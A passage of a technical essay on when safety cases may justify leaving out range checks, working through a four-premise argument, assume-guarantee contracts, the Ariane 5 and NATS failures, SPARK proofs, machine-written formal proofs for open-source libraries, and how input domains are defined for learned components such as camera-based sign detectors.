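# Assumed input ranges and bounded outputs of learned components in safety arguments

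## Range checks, exception handlers and the argument for leaving them out

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Makers of railway signals, military equipment and, increasingly, automated vehicles write them for regulators and for their own engineers. The British Ministry of Defence's standard on safety cases, as reproduced in ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case for a particular use of the system in a particular setting. A component that moves to a new vehicle therefore needs a new argument, even if its code is unchanged. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) extends the format to AI systems and requires the argument to cover the whole system.

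A program receives values from sensors, other programs or people. A value outside the expected limits can stop the program or, worse, let it continue with meaningless data. Engineers usually guard against this with a range check. Sometimes they leave the check out and argue in the safety case that the value can never leave its limits. That argument has four premises and fails if any of them is false.

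### Checks and exceptions

A car might have a routine that counts how often a wheel turns and calculates the speed. If the wheel measures 2 metres around, one turn per second means 7.2 km/h. The routine stores the speed in a single byte, which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255, and passes it to the gearbox controller and the door locks.

```
speed = 7.2 * wheel_turns_per_second

if speed < 0 or speed > 255:         # range check
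    speed_byte = last_good_speed     # substitute value
    report_fault()
else:
    speed_byte = round(speed)
```

The line beginning with "if" is a range check, the simplest kind of guard. A guard is code that checks a value at run time and acts if the value is unacceptable. This one replaces an unacceptable value with the last good speed. AUTOSAR's *Explanation of Error Handling on Application Level*, a guide from the consortium that writes common software standards for cars, treats such substitutes as a partial remedy because later calculations can proceed but the fault remains.

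Without the guard, a wheel turning 36 times a second gives 259 km/h, which does not fit in the byte. The result depends on the programming language. Many languages let a program store only the lowest eight bits of a whole number, so 259 becomes 3 without an error. Ada, a language common in aerospace, checks the conversion itself and raises an exception, the signal that an operation has no valid result. The Ada Reference Manual's *Exceptions* defines raising an exception as abandoning normal execution to draw attention to the situation, and handling it as performing some actions in response. The code that performs those actions is the exception handler. Without one, the exception can end the program.

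A plausibility check tests whether a value is consistent with what else is known. A speed reading of 90 km/h passes the range check above, but the car cannot be going that fast if the engine is idling in first gear with the clutch engaged. Comparing the speed, engine speed and gear ratio would reveal the error, but not which reading is wrong.

AUTOSAR uses the term "plausibility checks" for both range checks and other checks on whether a value is plausible, including limits on how fast a single value may change. Part 7 of the International Electrotechnical Commission's functional safety standard 61508 (IEC, 2000) lists the two separately, recommending that programs range-check their variables and, where possible, also check values for plausibility. The distinction is worth keeping because an argument that a value always lies between 0 and 255 can make a range check redundant without removing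 the need for a plausibility check. Since the standard recommends checking, anyone who omits a check should justify the omission.

### Why engineers leave checks out

AUTOSAR describes hand-written checks as simple if-statements that in most cases have predictable timing and need little memory. The overhead builds up when a compiler adds a check to every array access, division and conversion, because it may add thousands, many of them inside loops. In *Suppressing Run-Time Checks*, a manual page for an Ada compiler, OC Systems advises that removing these checks often saves more space and time than any optimisation, but recommends it only for well-tested, time-critical code. *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports that engineers left some conversions unprotected on the Ariane 5 rocket lost in 1996 to meet a processor workload target of 80%.

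Fallback branches are also hard to test. If the design rules out a speed above 255, no normal test will reach the fallback branch. Testers have to force a false value into the program, which puts it in a state it should never enter in real use. A project that must show that its tests execute every branch has to do this extra work for each fallback. Untested fallback code is itself a risk, and so is a check whose limits nobody updated when the product last changed.

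A badly chosen handler can also do harm. On 28 August 2023 NATS, the company that runs most British air traffic control, received a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris in which two waypoints had the same code, DVL, one for Devils Lake in North Dakota and one for Deauville in France. According to The Independent's account of the official report, NATS's software calculated that the flight would leave British airspace well before entering it. A plausibility check rejected this result and raised a critical exception, and the handler put the system into maintenance mode. The backup system then applied the same logic to the same plan and shut itself off too, all within 20 seconds. The Stack reported that capacity fell from 800 flight plans an hour to about 60 and that more than 700,000 passengers had their flights delayed or cancelled.

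The NATS incident supports a narrower exception handler, if the designers could have made one safe, but not removing the check. NATS reported that safety was maintained throughout, and Computer Weekly noted the investigators' finding that the primary system had acted as programmed. The check kept apparently corrupt data from reaching controllers. The damage came from a response that stopped automatic processing of every flight because of a problem with one, and from a backup that used the same logic.

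### What an omitted check costs when the assumption fails

An Ada programmer can suppress a check, which means asking the compiler to leave it out. *Exceptional Situations*, by the Ada Rapporteur Group, which maintains the language standard, defines suppressing a check as asserting that it cannot fail. If the check would have failed, the program may behave in arbitrary ways, which *Suppressing Checks* in the Ada Reference Manual calls "erroneous" execution. The compiler may also ignore the request and keep the check, so a team that suppresses a check and removes its handler may still get an exception, with nothing to catch it.

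In the speed example, probably no component would report a fault. The byte holds 3, every later calculation uses 3 as a normal speed, and the gearbox controller selects first gear.

A missing handler can do as much damage as a missing check. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model depends on a file that lists its features, the traits on which it bases a prediction. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that the software saved time by reserving memory in advance for at most 200 features, and that about 60 were in use. A change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows, and the file grew past 200 features. The newer version of the company's software checked the size but had no code to handle the resulting error, so it crashed, and visitors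 across the network saw error pages. Core traffic took about three hours to recover. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so sites with rules against bots would have turned away many genuine visitors.

The failure came from an assumption about a file that Cloudflare generated itself, not from a malfunction in the model. The limit was more than three times normal use, but that margin did not help because the cause was unrelated to normal use. One of the remedies Prince listed was to treat such files with the same suspicion as user input.

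### The argument in four premises

Suppose the engineer responsible for the speed routine wants to remove the guard. A complete argument for doing so runs as follows.

1. Input premise: every input the component receives in service lies in the assumed domain.
2. Output premise: for every input in the assumed domain, the component runs without an exception and its output lies in the stated range.
3. Implementation premise: the program that runs in service behaves like the one that the engineers analysed.
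4. Tolerance premise: whatever receives the output remains safe for every value in the stated range.

Conclusion: the system stays safe without the guard, since no exception will arise and no output will put the receiver in danger.

Let *D* be the assumed domain, *R* the stated range, *f* the component as analysed and *g* the program in service. The input premise is that the input *x* lies in *D*. The output premise then implies that *f*(*x*) exists and lies in *R*. The implementation premise gives *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*), so *g*(*x*) also lies in *R*, and the tolerance premise implies that every value in *R* is safe to receive. For the speed routine, *D* might be 0 to 35 turns per second and *R* might be 0 to 255 km/h, since the highest speed would be 35 × 7.2 = 252 km/h.

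The argument needs all of its premises. A driven wheel spinning on ice turns faster than the car moves, so a car with a top speed of 210 km/h can exceed the 30 turns per second that its wheels stay below in normal driving. That normal limit is well inside the domain, but if a wheel reaches 40 turns per second, the input premise is false. The engineer could widen the domain to 40 to allow for ice, but then the output premise fails, because 40 × 7.2 = 288, which is out of range. In general, widening the domain makes the input premise easier to defend and the output premise harder to defend.

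The implementation premise can fail even if both of those hold. If a later software release adapts the routine to wheels with a circumference of 2.2 metres, the routine will convert 35 turns per second to 277 km/h, and the old analysis will apply only to the earlier version.

The tolerance premise is the easiest to forget. The first three premises establish only that the output is in the range, so the receiver must be safe with any value in that range at any moment, including a wrong one. If the sensor fails and reports zero turns, the input is in the domain, the output of 0 km/h is in the range, and the program does what the analysis predicted. But if the door locks release whenever the speed output is 0, they will release on the motorway. Where the receiver needs a correct value, the safety case also needs evidence of correctness, which a bound does not provide.

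If the output bound holds for every input the component can receive, the input premise is unnecessary. Suppose the sensor delivers its count in a five-bit register, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 31. The highest speed the routine can compute is then 223 km/h, and the safety argument doesn't have to address ice. However, the argument depends more on the tolerance premise, because a meaningless input produces an output that looks normal.

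### Assume-guarantee contracts

Computer scientists formalize much of this with assume-guarantee contracts. A contract is a pair (*A*, *G*), where *A* is a component's assumption about its inputs and *G* is its guarantee about its outputs. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines a component as meeting the contract if it satisfies *A* ⇒ *G*, and an environment as valid if it satisfies *A*. For the speed routine, *A* is "between 0 and 35 turns per second" and *G* is "no exception, and a result between 0 and 255". The output premise then amounts to the claim that the component meets its contract, and the input premise to the claim that the environment is valid. The tolerance premise links this contract to those of the gearbox controller and the door locks, whose assumptions must allow everything that *G* permits. A bound that holds for every input corresponds to a contract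 whose assumption is always true.

*A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) sets out the scheme's practical attraction, which is that engineers can analyse each component separately. The scheme does not cover the implementation premise, though, because its proof concerns a model of the component. Someone still has to show that the result holds for the program in the car.

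A contract also places no requirements on a component when its assumption fails. The statement *A* ⇒ *G* is true whenever *A* is false, so a component can meet its contract and still crash on an input outside the domain. This is easy to overlook when contracts are probabilistic. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, defines the probability that a system satisfies a contract as the probability that a run makes *A* ⇒ *G* true. If the assumption fails in 30% of runs and the guarantee fails in a tenth of the others, that probability is 0.93, yet the assumption and the guarantee hold together in only 63% of runs. A safety case that uses the higher figure needs separate evidence that the assumption holds.

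### Learned components

A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from written rules. The most common kind is a neural network, a long calculation with numerical settings called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. Two imaginary car components show how differently the four premises can apply.

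The first is a small network that turns six sensor readings into a brake command. The readings are the car's own speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead, the speed at which the gap is closing, the slope of the road, the brake pressure and the outside temperature. The command is a number between 0 (no braking) and 1 (full braking). Each reading has a unit and physical limits, so an engineer can at least write down a domain like the speed routine's.

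The other is a stop-sign detector, which receives a camera image and returns the position of any stop sign, with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Pixel values have limits too, but these hardly restrict what the image shows. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem with photographs of stop signs in ordinary and harsh conditions. A system trained on the ordinary ones would have difficulty with the others, even where the harsh conditions belong to its operational design domain, the conditions under which it is supposed to work. The study also notes that training data in effect serve as a learned component's specification, which is always incomplete.

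These premises are harder to support for learned components. The input premise is harder to support because a list of permitted values may give little information about which situations will arise. The output premise is harder because the behaviour depends on thousands or millions of weights that no engineer can review line by line. Retraining the network, or converting it to the less precise arithmetic of a car's processor, can change its behaviour after the analysis, which weakens the implementation premise. The tolerance premise is also weaker, because a trained network can produce any value in its range at the wrong moment even when no part of the system has broken.

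## Conventional software: the Ariane 5 failure and proofs that no exception can occur

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, as flight 501. About 40 seconds into the launch sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) estimated that the failure cost about 1.9 billion French francs ($370 million) and delayed the programme by a year. An inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the explosion to a number that was too large for its data type. Engineers had considered adding a guard for that number but decided against it.

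### The unprotected conversion

Ariane 5 measured its orientation and movement with an inertial reference system, a unit containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer. The unit sent angles and velocities to the main on-board computer, which steered the rocket by swivelling its nozzles. The rocket carried two units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Their design was almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

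Part of the software aligned the unit before launch by working out which way was down and which was north. In doing so, it calculated a value called horizontal bias, or BH, which indicated how precise the alignment was and depended on the horizontal velocity the unit sensed. The program converted BH from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer.

A floating-point format stores digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation, so 64 bits can cover values up to about 10³⁰⁸. A 16-bit signed integer can only hold whole numbers from -32,768 to 32,767. Converting 20,000.3 to such an integer gives 20,000, with a small rounding error, but 40,000.3 is too large to convert. On Ariane, an out-of-range conversion of this kind raised an exception that the board calls an Operand Error.

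According to Lions, the engineers analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk of an Operand Error. They protected four and left the other three, including BH, unprotected to meet the 80% workload target. They chose those three because they reasoned that the values were either physically limited or far from the limit.

### Which premises held

This was the four-premise argument from the previous section, applied to a single conversion. The assumed domain was every BH value that rounds to a number between -32,768 and 32,767. The output premise was true because every such value converts without an exception. The implementation premise was also true because the program in flight did what its source code specified, and the board's investigators reproduced the failure by running the same software with the flight's actual trajectory.

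The input premise was true for Ariane 4 but false for Ariane 5. During the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight, BH stays below the limit by an adequate margin. Ariane 5 accelerates harder at the start and follows a different path, so its horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast. As an invented example, suppose BH peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4, less than a third of the limit. If BH rose in proportion to velocity, it would reach 50,000 on Ariane 5, which is over the limit.

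The Lions inquiry board found no evidence that anyone used trajectory data to analyse the three unprotected variables. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the inertial unit's requirements. The board also found that when the designers decided not to protect BH, they had not fully understood what values it could take after lift-off. The engineers therefore had weak grounds for their conclusion even on Ariane 4, where it happened to be true. Each successful Ariane 4 flight would have made that conclusion look better founded than it was.

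The software didn't need to calculate BH in flight, because alignment gives meaningful results only while the rocket is standing still. On Ariane 4, the alignment function kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode so that the crew could restart a countdown stopped in its last seconds without repeating the alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share the same software. BH overflowed about 30 seconds after lift-off, about ten seconds before the function would have stopped by itself.

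The tolerance premise is less clear-cut. Because the alignment function had no purpose after lift-off, a wrong BH value would probably have done no harm, and a guard that capped BH at 32,767 might well have saved the rocket. The rest of the system could not tolerate an exception, and the argument for leaving out the guard was based on the assumption that none would occur.

### From an exception to the loss of the rocket

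The inertial unit's specification required it to respond to an exception by reporting the failure on the data bus, saving a record of the circumstances and shutting down its processor. Lions attributes this to a habit in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware failures. If a chip fails at random, shutting down the unit and switching to a healthy spare is sensible. On flight 501, however, the spare was running the same program with the same movements as input. The standby unit stopped first and the active unit about 0.05 seconds later, although neither had a hardware fault. Restarting them would not have helped, because a unit cannot easily work out its orientation again in mid-flight. In 2023 the NATS backup was also running the same program on the same input as the primary system.

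The rocket turned because the on-board computer treated a diagnostic bit pattern from the active inertial unit as flight data. The computer swivelled the nozzles to their extreme position to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket swung more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, aerodynamic forces tore the boosters from the main stage, and the separation triggered the self-destruct system. The on-board computer therefore could not safely handle everything the inertial unit could send, and considering only BH in a safety argument would not have revealed this problem.

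The board recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best available data. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's announcement of its response, lists several repairs, including switching off alignment after lift-off and no longer shutting down the processor when it detects a fault. Neither of these two repairs depends on a correct assumption about the range of BH.

### Why nobody noticed

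Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to leave BH unprotected. But the board found no reference to a justification in the source code, and concluded that the volume of project documents had effectively, though not deliberately, hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The inertial unit's specification did not state the operating limits that its implementation imposed. Lions argues that declaring such limits should be mandatory for mission-critical equipment and would have exposed the conflict with the Ariane 5 trajectory.

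The board concluded that the supplier could also have exposed the failure by putting a unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated accelerometer signals for an Ariane 5 launch. Nobody ran this test, mainly because the specification did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory.

The project also simulated many complete flights, but with software models in place of the two inertial units. It had originally planned to connect the real electronics but dropped this in 1992, partly because the units were already considered qualified and partly because the test equipment could not generate signals precise enough for the navigation software. The board accepted these reasons as technically valid but thought the project should have given up some precision in order to test the whole system. According to ESA, the simulations did not take the alignment function into account, so running more of them would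 not have produced the overflow.

### The dispute over the lesson

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, defended much of what the engineers did. They argued that anyone who has proved that a condition cannot occur need not check for it, and that the analysis of BH was correct for Ariane 4. Their view of the analysis is generous, given what the board found about it. They blamed the reuse of a module whose most important limit did not appear in its code. Their remedy, design by contract, gives each routine a precondition that callers must satisfy and a postcondition that the routine must then satisfy. This applies the assume-guarantee idea to a few lines of code. In Eiffel, a language that Meyer designed, the conversion routine would have carried the precondition `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`.

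Jézéquel and Meyer thought that an explicit precondition on the input would probably have prevented the crash. Testers could have switched it on as a run-time check, though Jézéquel and Meyer conceded that the limit on processor load would probably have ruled out the check in flight. They relied mainly on reviewers, who would have compared every call with the precondition and seen that Ariane 5 violated it.

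Garlington, a developer of flight-control software for military aircraft, disagreed in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997). Garlington pointed out that many things would have had to go right. Someone would have had to correctly write down a limit that the team considered very unlikely to matter. The reviewers would then have needed to read the code, understand the rocket as well as the software, and have the right data.

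The limit itself is easy to get wrong. The precondition proposed by Jézéquel and Meyer has no lower bound, so a value of -40,000 satisfies it and still overflows. `Maximum_bias` is also not necessarily 32,767, because such conversions often rescale the value. An illustrative program by Garlington scales a bias between -25 and 25 to the whole 16-bit range, so a bias of 20 becomes 26,214 and anything noticeably above 25 overflows. Garlington also objected that the proposed routine converted one integer to another, when the real error came from converting a floating-point number. This objection holds for the web version of the article but not for the printed one.

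Even with the precondition, no reviewer at the supplier could have checked BH against the Ariane 5 trajectory, because the partners had left the trajectory out of the requirements. This is the hardest objection for Jézéquel and Meyer to answer. A test with the precondition check enabled would also have passed if the testers had used Ariane 4 conditions. Garlington preferred a realistic test of the integrated system, which would have caught the error without any change of language or method.

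Jézéquel replied that the article was much less ambitious than Garlington supposed. In the newsgroup post *Interresting thread in comp.lang.eiffel* (2000), Meyer wrote that Eiffel alone would not have avoided the bug, and that the point was the habit of working with contracts.

Le Lann argued that the failure was not a software error. The range of BH depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, which physics and mission planning determine, so programmers cannot be expected to guess it. In his view, the engineers responsible for the whole system should have worked out the range for Ariane 5 and specified a variable large enough to hold it. If the supplier had built the same 16-bit conversion into a chip, the rocket would have failed in the same way.

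Le Lann also criticised the use of two identical units. A design fault affects every copy, so adding copies does not help. Engineers must either prove that there are no such faults or use units with different designs. Le Lann suggested that the on-board computer could have checked the data it received, without adding to the load on the inertial unit's processor. That might have prevented the violent turn, but with both units shut down the computer would still have had no valid data to steer by. Le Lann describes BH as determining the nozzle commands, whereas the board describes it as an indicator of alignment precision, but the argument about who should have set the range does not depend on this difference.

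These positions are more compatible than the tone of the debate suggests. A precondition in the code would have made the limit easy to find, but only someone with the trajectory data could have seen that Ariane 5 would exceed it. The board addressed both points by recommending that the project identify every implicit assumption about the values of quantities, include trajectory data in specifications, and give justification documents the same attention as code.

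### Proving that a check cannot fail

"Further reasoning" is a weak basis for removing a check. In conventional software, engineers can often replace such reasoning with a proof. One established way to do this is to write the program in SPARK, a subset of Ada. SPARK restricts features that make a program's behaviour hard to determine from its text, such as two names for the same variable. The tool GNATprove examines the source code without running it. For each operation that could raise an exception, such as a division, an array access or a conversion, it generates a verification condition, a logical formula that is true only if the operation can never raise that exception. Automatic theorem provers then try to prove the formula for all permitted values.

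The following example converts a bias to 16 bits. The rule that the bias is 100 times the velocity is invented.

```ada
type Int_16 is range -32_768 .. 32_767;
subtype Velocity is Long_Float range 0.0 .. 250.0;  -- metres per second

function To_Int_16 (Bias : Long_Float) return Int_16 is
  (Int_16 (Bias))
with Pre => Bias in -32_768.0 .. 32_767.0;

function Scaled_Bias (V : Velocity) return Int_16 is
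  (To_Int_16 (100.0 * V));
```

The line that begins "with Pre" is the precondition of `To_Int_16`. GNATprove uses it twice. Inside the function it assumes the precondition and has to show that the conversion cannot overflow:

-32,768 ≤ *b* ≤ 32,767 ⇒ -32,768 ≤ round(*b*) ≤ 32,767

This is plainly true. At the call in `Scaled_Bias`, the tool has to show that the precondition holds for every velocity that the type allows:

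0 ≤ *v* ≤ 250 ⇒ -32,768 ≤ 100*v* ≤ 32,767

This is also true, because 100 × 250 = 25,000. The proof justifies having the compiler omit the overflow check.

If the engineers move the code to a faster rocket and raise the maximum velocity fivefold, to 1,250 metres per second, the largest bias becomes 125,000. The second formula is then false, and GNATprove reports the call as unproved. The function `To_Int_16` needs no new proof. GNATprove makes the comparison that Jézéquel and Meyer expected from reviewers, and repeats it for every call each time the team runs the analysis.

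A check can go unproved even when the code is correct. The provers may run out of time, or they may lack facts about a loop, usually a loop invariant, which is a statement that is true on every pass through the loop. The team can supply the missing facts, rewrite the code or keep the run-time check. On a processor with a tight workload limit, choosing checks by proof is better than judging which variables look safe, because the processor runs only the checks that nobody has managed to prove unnecessary.

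### What remains assumed at the boundary

The proof above starts from the declared range of `Velocity`. If the value comes from a sensor, GNATprove assumes it is in that range, but the Ada type doesn't prevent a broken sensor from delivering 900. The usual solution is to read the raw number into a wider type and compare it with the limits before using it. This single check where the value enters the program then supports all the proofs that rely on the range, and the checks inside the program can be removed.

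An input check still leaves engineers to decide what the software should do when it rejects a value. A proof that no exception can occur would not have saved flight 501 if the engineers had copied the velocity range from Ariane 4, because the provers would have accepted every formula and the rocket would still have exceeded the range. As Le Lann argued, the range has to come from the mission.

A proof about Ada source code applies to the running program only if the compiler translates the code correctly. Where SPARK code calls routines in another language, the tool relies on the contracts written for those routines. The tool also does not show that the program will have enough memory.

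The blog post *log who watches the watchers* describes a recent crash in lean-zip, a library for compressed ZIP files in Lean, a language that supports both programs and proofs. The library's proofs cover compression and decompression but not the code that reads the archive's table of contents. That code takes the size of each entry from the file and requests that much data without comparing it with the file's real size. A 156-byte file with a claimed size of several exabytes crashed the program, because no computer has that much memory. The ordinary unzip program checks the size first. The proofs were correct for the code they covered, but the program needed one more range check before that code.

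### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, this kind of work was practical for few projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that formal verification has historically taken years of expert effort. In a joint project with Theorem, a company specialising in such proofs, Anthropic used its model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the size of the result in its title.

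The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running a program on many generated inputs to try to crash it. Each library already had small test programs for fuzzing. Claude turned these tests into formal specifications and wrote proofs that the programs meet them. Rocq, a separate program, checked the proofs, so nobody has to read 180 million lines or trust the model that wrote them.

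EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the guarantee that, for 239 entry points, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Fuzzing could not show this, because even a 100-byte file has 256¹⁰⁰ possible contents, more than 10²⁴⁰.

Unlike the one on Ariane, the assumed domain here limits the length of the input but not its content, so it includes corrupt files and files that an attacker has designed to cause a crash. An application that uses such a library can make the input premise true with one comparison, by rejecting files that are too long. The size limit still matters. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report on the project, mentions an error in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of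 input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. A similar error that needed 70 megabytes would lie outside the guarantee.

The implementation premise is in some ways stronger than in SPARK, because the proofs concern the compiled machine code, so a compiler error cannot make the program differ from what was analyzed. But the machine code is for RISC-V, an open processor design, and the proofs rely on a model of that processor and of the Linux operating system. According to RBC-Ukraine, they cover only single-threaded programs that have all their library code built in. Compiling the same library for a laptop with another kind of processor produces a different program, and these proofs do not apply to it.

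The guarantee also does not mean that the output is correct. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a black rectangle could satisfy it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, written for a company that sells verification, stress that a proof covers only its own model and specification. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, writes that somebody must first define formally how an application should behave. This was easier for the library project. Hardly anyone wants a decoder to crash, so the engineers did not have to settle what a good image is, and the existing tests already defined where the input enters.

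### What made the proofs possible

In both cases the input is easy to describe. The SPARK function has one variable with a name, a unit and two limits, and each library test receives one sequence of bytes of known length. The Ada standard and the RISC-V specification define what each operation does with such values, so a prover can determine the results for all of them without testing any. A program can also check the preconditions, because they only compare a velocity with two numbers or a file's length with one.

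In 1996, the Ariane engineers had most of the information they needed to check whether a conversion could overflow. They had narrowed the problem to seven named variables, Ada defined the conversion, and the limit was 32,767. They could have calculated BH, the horizontal bias variable, for the first 40 seconds of the planned Ariane 5 trajectory and compared its highest value with that limit.

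## What an input range means for images, text and long lists of features

The failure on Ariane 5 came from one variable with two limits. "In range" had a single meaning for that variable, even though nobody checked whether it was true. A learned component may receive six numbers or a million, and engineers then use "in range" for at least five different conditions:

1. Each number lies within its own limits.
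2. The numbers can occur together.
3. The situation that produced them lies inside the operational design domain (ODD).
4. The input is like the training data.
5. The model handles the input correctly.

An input can meet some of these conditions and fail others, which matters because the input premise and the output premise must refer to the same domain. Suppose a team tests a stop-sign detector on ordinary road scenes, and the car checks only that pixel values lie between 0 and 255. The team then has evidence about the detector's outputs on ordinary road scenes, but the check guarantees only that an input belongs to the much larger set of images with pixel values in that range.

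### Limits on single numbers and on combinations

For the brake-command network, an engineer might set these limits: own speed 0 to 70 metres per second, gap to the vehicle ahead 0 to 200 metres, closing speed -70 to 70 metres per second, slope -30% to 30%, brake pressure 0 to 200 bar and outside temperature -40 to 60 °C. Mathematicians call such a domain a box, and a program can check whether a set of input values falls inside it with twelve comparisons.

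Much of the box is empty in practice. The speed of the vehicle ahead equals the car's own speed *v* minus the closing speed *c*. If that vehicle also drives forward at no more than 70 metres per second, then 0 ≤ *v* - *c* ≤ 70, which rules out half of the speed pairs in the box. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a closing speed of 40 is within both individual limits, but the other vehicle would have to be coming towards it at 30. Deciding which combinations "cannot occur" also takes knowledge of roads. One more comparison would exclude this case, but a wrong-way driver on a motorway produces such readings, and the car needs to brake when that happens.

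A wrong value can also fall within its limits. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls such a value an inlier and gives the example of a Fahrenheit temperature recorded as Celsius. A reading of 30 °F, just below freezing, would reach the brake network as 30 °C, the temperature of a hot day.

When a model takes a long list of features, each feature can still have limits, but nobody can review which combinations of values make sense. If an engineer divides each of the six readings into "low" and "high", there are 64 combinations, and a team can discuss them one by one. Dividing the 60 or so features in Cloudflare's bot model the same way gives about 2⁶⁰ combinations, or roughly 10¹⁸.

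### Pixels and what they depict

A small camera image of 640 by 480 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is 921,600 numbers between 0 and 255. The number of possible images has about 2.2 million digits, and every one of those images passes a range check on its pixels, whether it is random coloured static or a sharp photograph of a kitchen. A length limit and a list of permitted characters likewise hardly restrict what a text can be about.

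Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for the British standards body BSI, deals with this by defining the input space twice. The guide applies a specification for AI safety in road vehicles to a camera-based sign detector. Its syntactic input space covers data formats and characteristics such as the size and resolution of the images. Its semantic input space covers the environment in which the vehicle must operate safely, and takes the form of an ODD. For the detector, Hawkins gives a simplified list of features that the ODD allows to vary:

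| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscured part of the sign | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

Even this short list has 1,728 combinations, and Hawkins requires data for every viable one. The example dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign. Showing each class once in every combination would take 74,304 images, though some combinations are impossible and would not need any.

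The team settles both definitions during development. The syntactic space depends on the camera the designers choose. The ODD gains detail as the team learns which features of the environment affect the detector's output. In the example, tests with artificial haze showed that the chosen model met its performance requirement up to a haze level of 0.5. If verification shows that a detector fails in thick fog, the team can collect more data, change the design, or ask the vehicle's designers to limit how much fog the vehicle may operate in.

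Restricting operation supports the premise about outputs, but the car then has to stay out of thicker fog. To enforce that limit, someone has to translate a fog level of 0.5 on an image-processing scale into something a driver or sensor can judge, such as metres of visibility.

Hawkins also places a preprocessor between the camera and the detector to even out brightness, remove sensor noise and resize images. It can also reject an image that is too dark or too noisy, or that shows signs of a damaged camera, and the vehicle can then switch to a safe state. The detector's developers can therefore assume that images have certain properties. The preprocessor serves the same purpose as the check on raw sensor values in SPARK. A noise limit would probably reject the coloured static, but it would not reject the image of the kitchen, which is well lit and in focus.

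### How aviation defines the domain

EASA's guidance on machine learning uses two terms where the car industry usually uses one. The operational domain (OD) describes the conditions for the whole system, while the ODD covers only the learned component. EASA defines the ODD by a set of parameters, each with a range and a distribution (how often each value occurs). One parameter's range may depend on another's value, as closing speed depends on own speed in the brake example.

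Developers have to trace the component's parameters to any corresponding system parameters. They may also need to add parameters that matter only to the component, such as a camera's contrast or blur from vibration. The component's ranges are often narrower than the system's, if the model performs well enough in only part of the OD. Occasionally they are wider, because training on a broader range can improve the model. For computer vision, EASA notes that some parameters need a "semantic approach", and it expects experts to review whether the list is correct and complete. All of this is guidance, and EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act.

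The experts' review matters because a list of parameters can omit something. EASA calls an input a novelty if it satisfies every listed parameter but would fall outside the ODD if the list had included one more. Smoke from a grass fire would be a novelty for Hawkins's detector, because it obscures the camera's view even when there is no rain or fog, the light is normal and the sign is undamaged.

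In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center applied EASA's definitions to a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. They used two neural networks, one for advice on climbing and descending and the other for advice on turning, to compress tables of advice that take up too much memory on aircraft computers. They first described how pilots would use the system, then listed its operating conditions, identified the functions the networks would perform, and derived an ODD for each network.

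The system operates between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, for example, but the climb-and-descend network uses only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. Each aircraft changes altitude by at most 5,000 feet per minute, and the network's time horizon is at most 60 seconds. Two aircraft can close a vertical gap of no more than 10,000 feet in that time, so the relative altitude ranges from -10,000 to 10,000 feet.

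Werner and colleagues count 16 attributes for the turning network. An earlier ODD for the same task, from the European research project MLEAP, has six: a time, a distance, two angles and two speeds. The longer list includes the type of aircraft and how fast it can turn. Because the shorter list omits the aircraft type, a helicopter could satisfy all six ranges, even though it moves differently from the aeroplanes the network is meant to advise.

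More detail also exposes more assumptions. Both networks' ODDs assume that the pilot reacts in 0 seconds and that the GPS has no error. The team took the reaction time from earlier research, and such simplifications are common in case studies. But if the ODDs are taken literally, no real flight falls within them, even when every number that reaches the network is within its limits.

Werner and colleagues acknowledge that the table format cannot express ranges that depend on each other. If one set of flight rules allowed speeds up to 250 knots and another up to 600, the table would list 0 to 600 for both. Most of the entries for distributions are still blank because they depend on data the team has not yet collected.

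### Inputs like the training data

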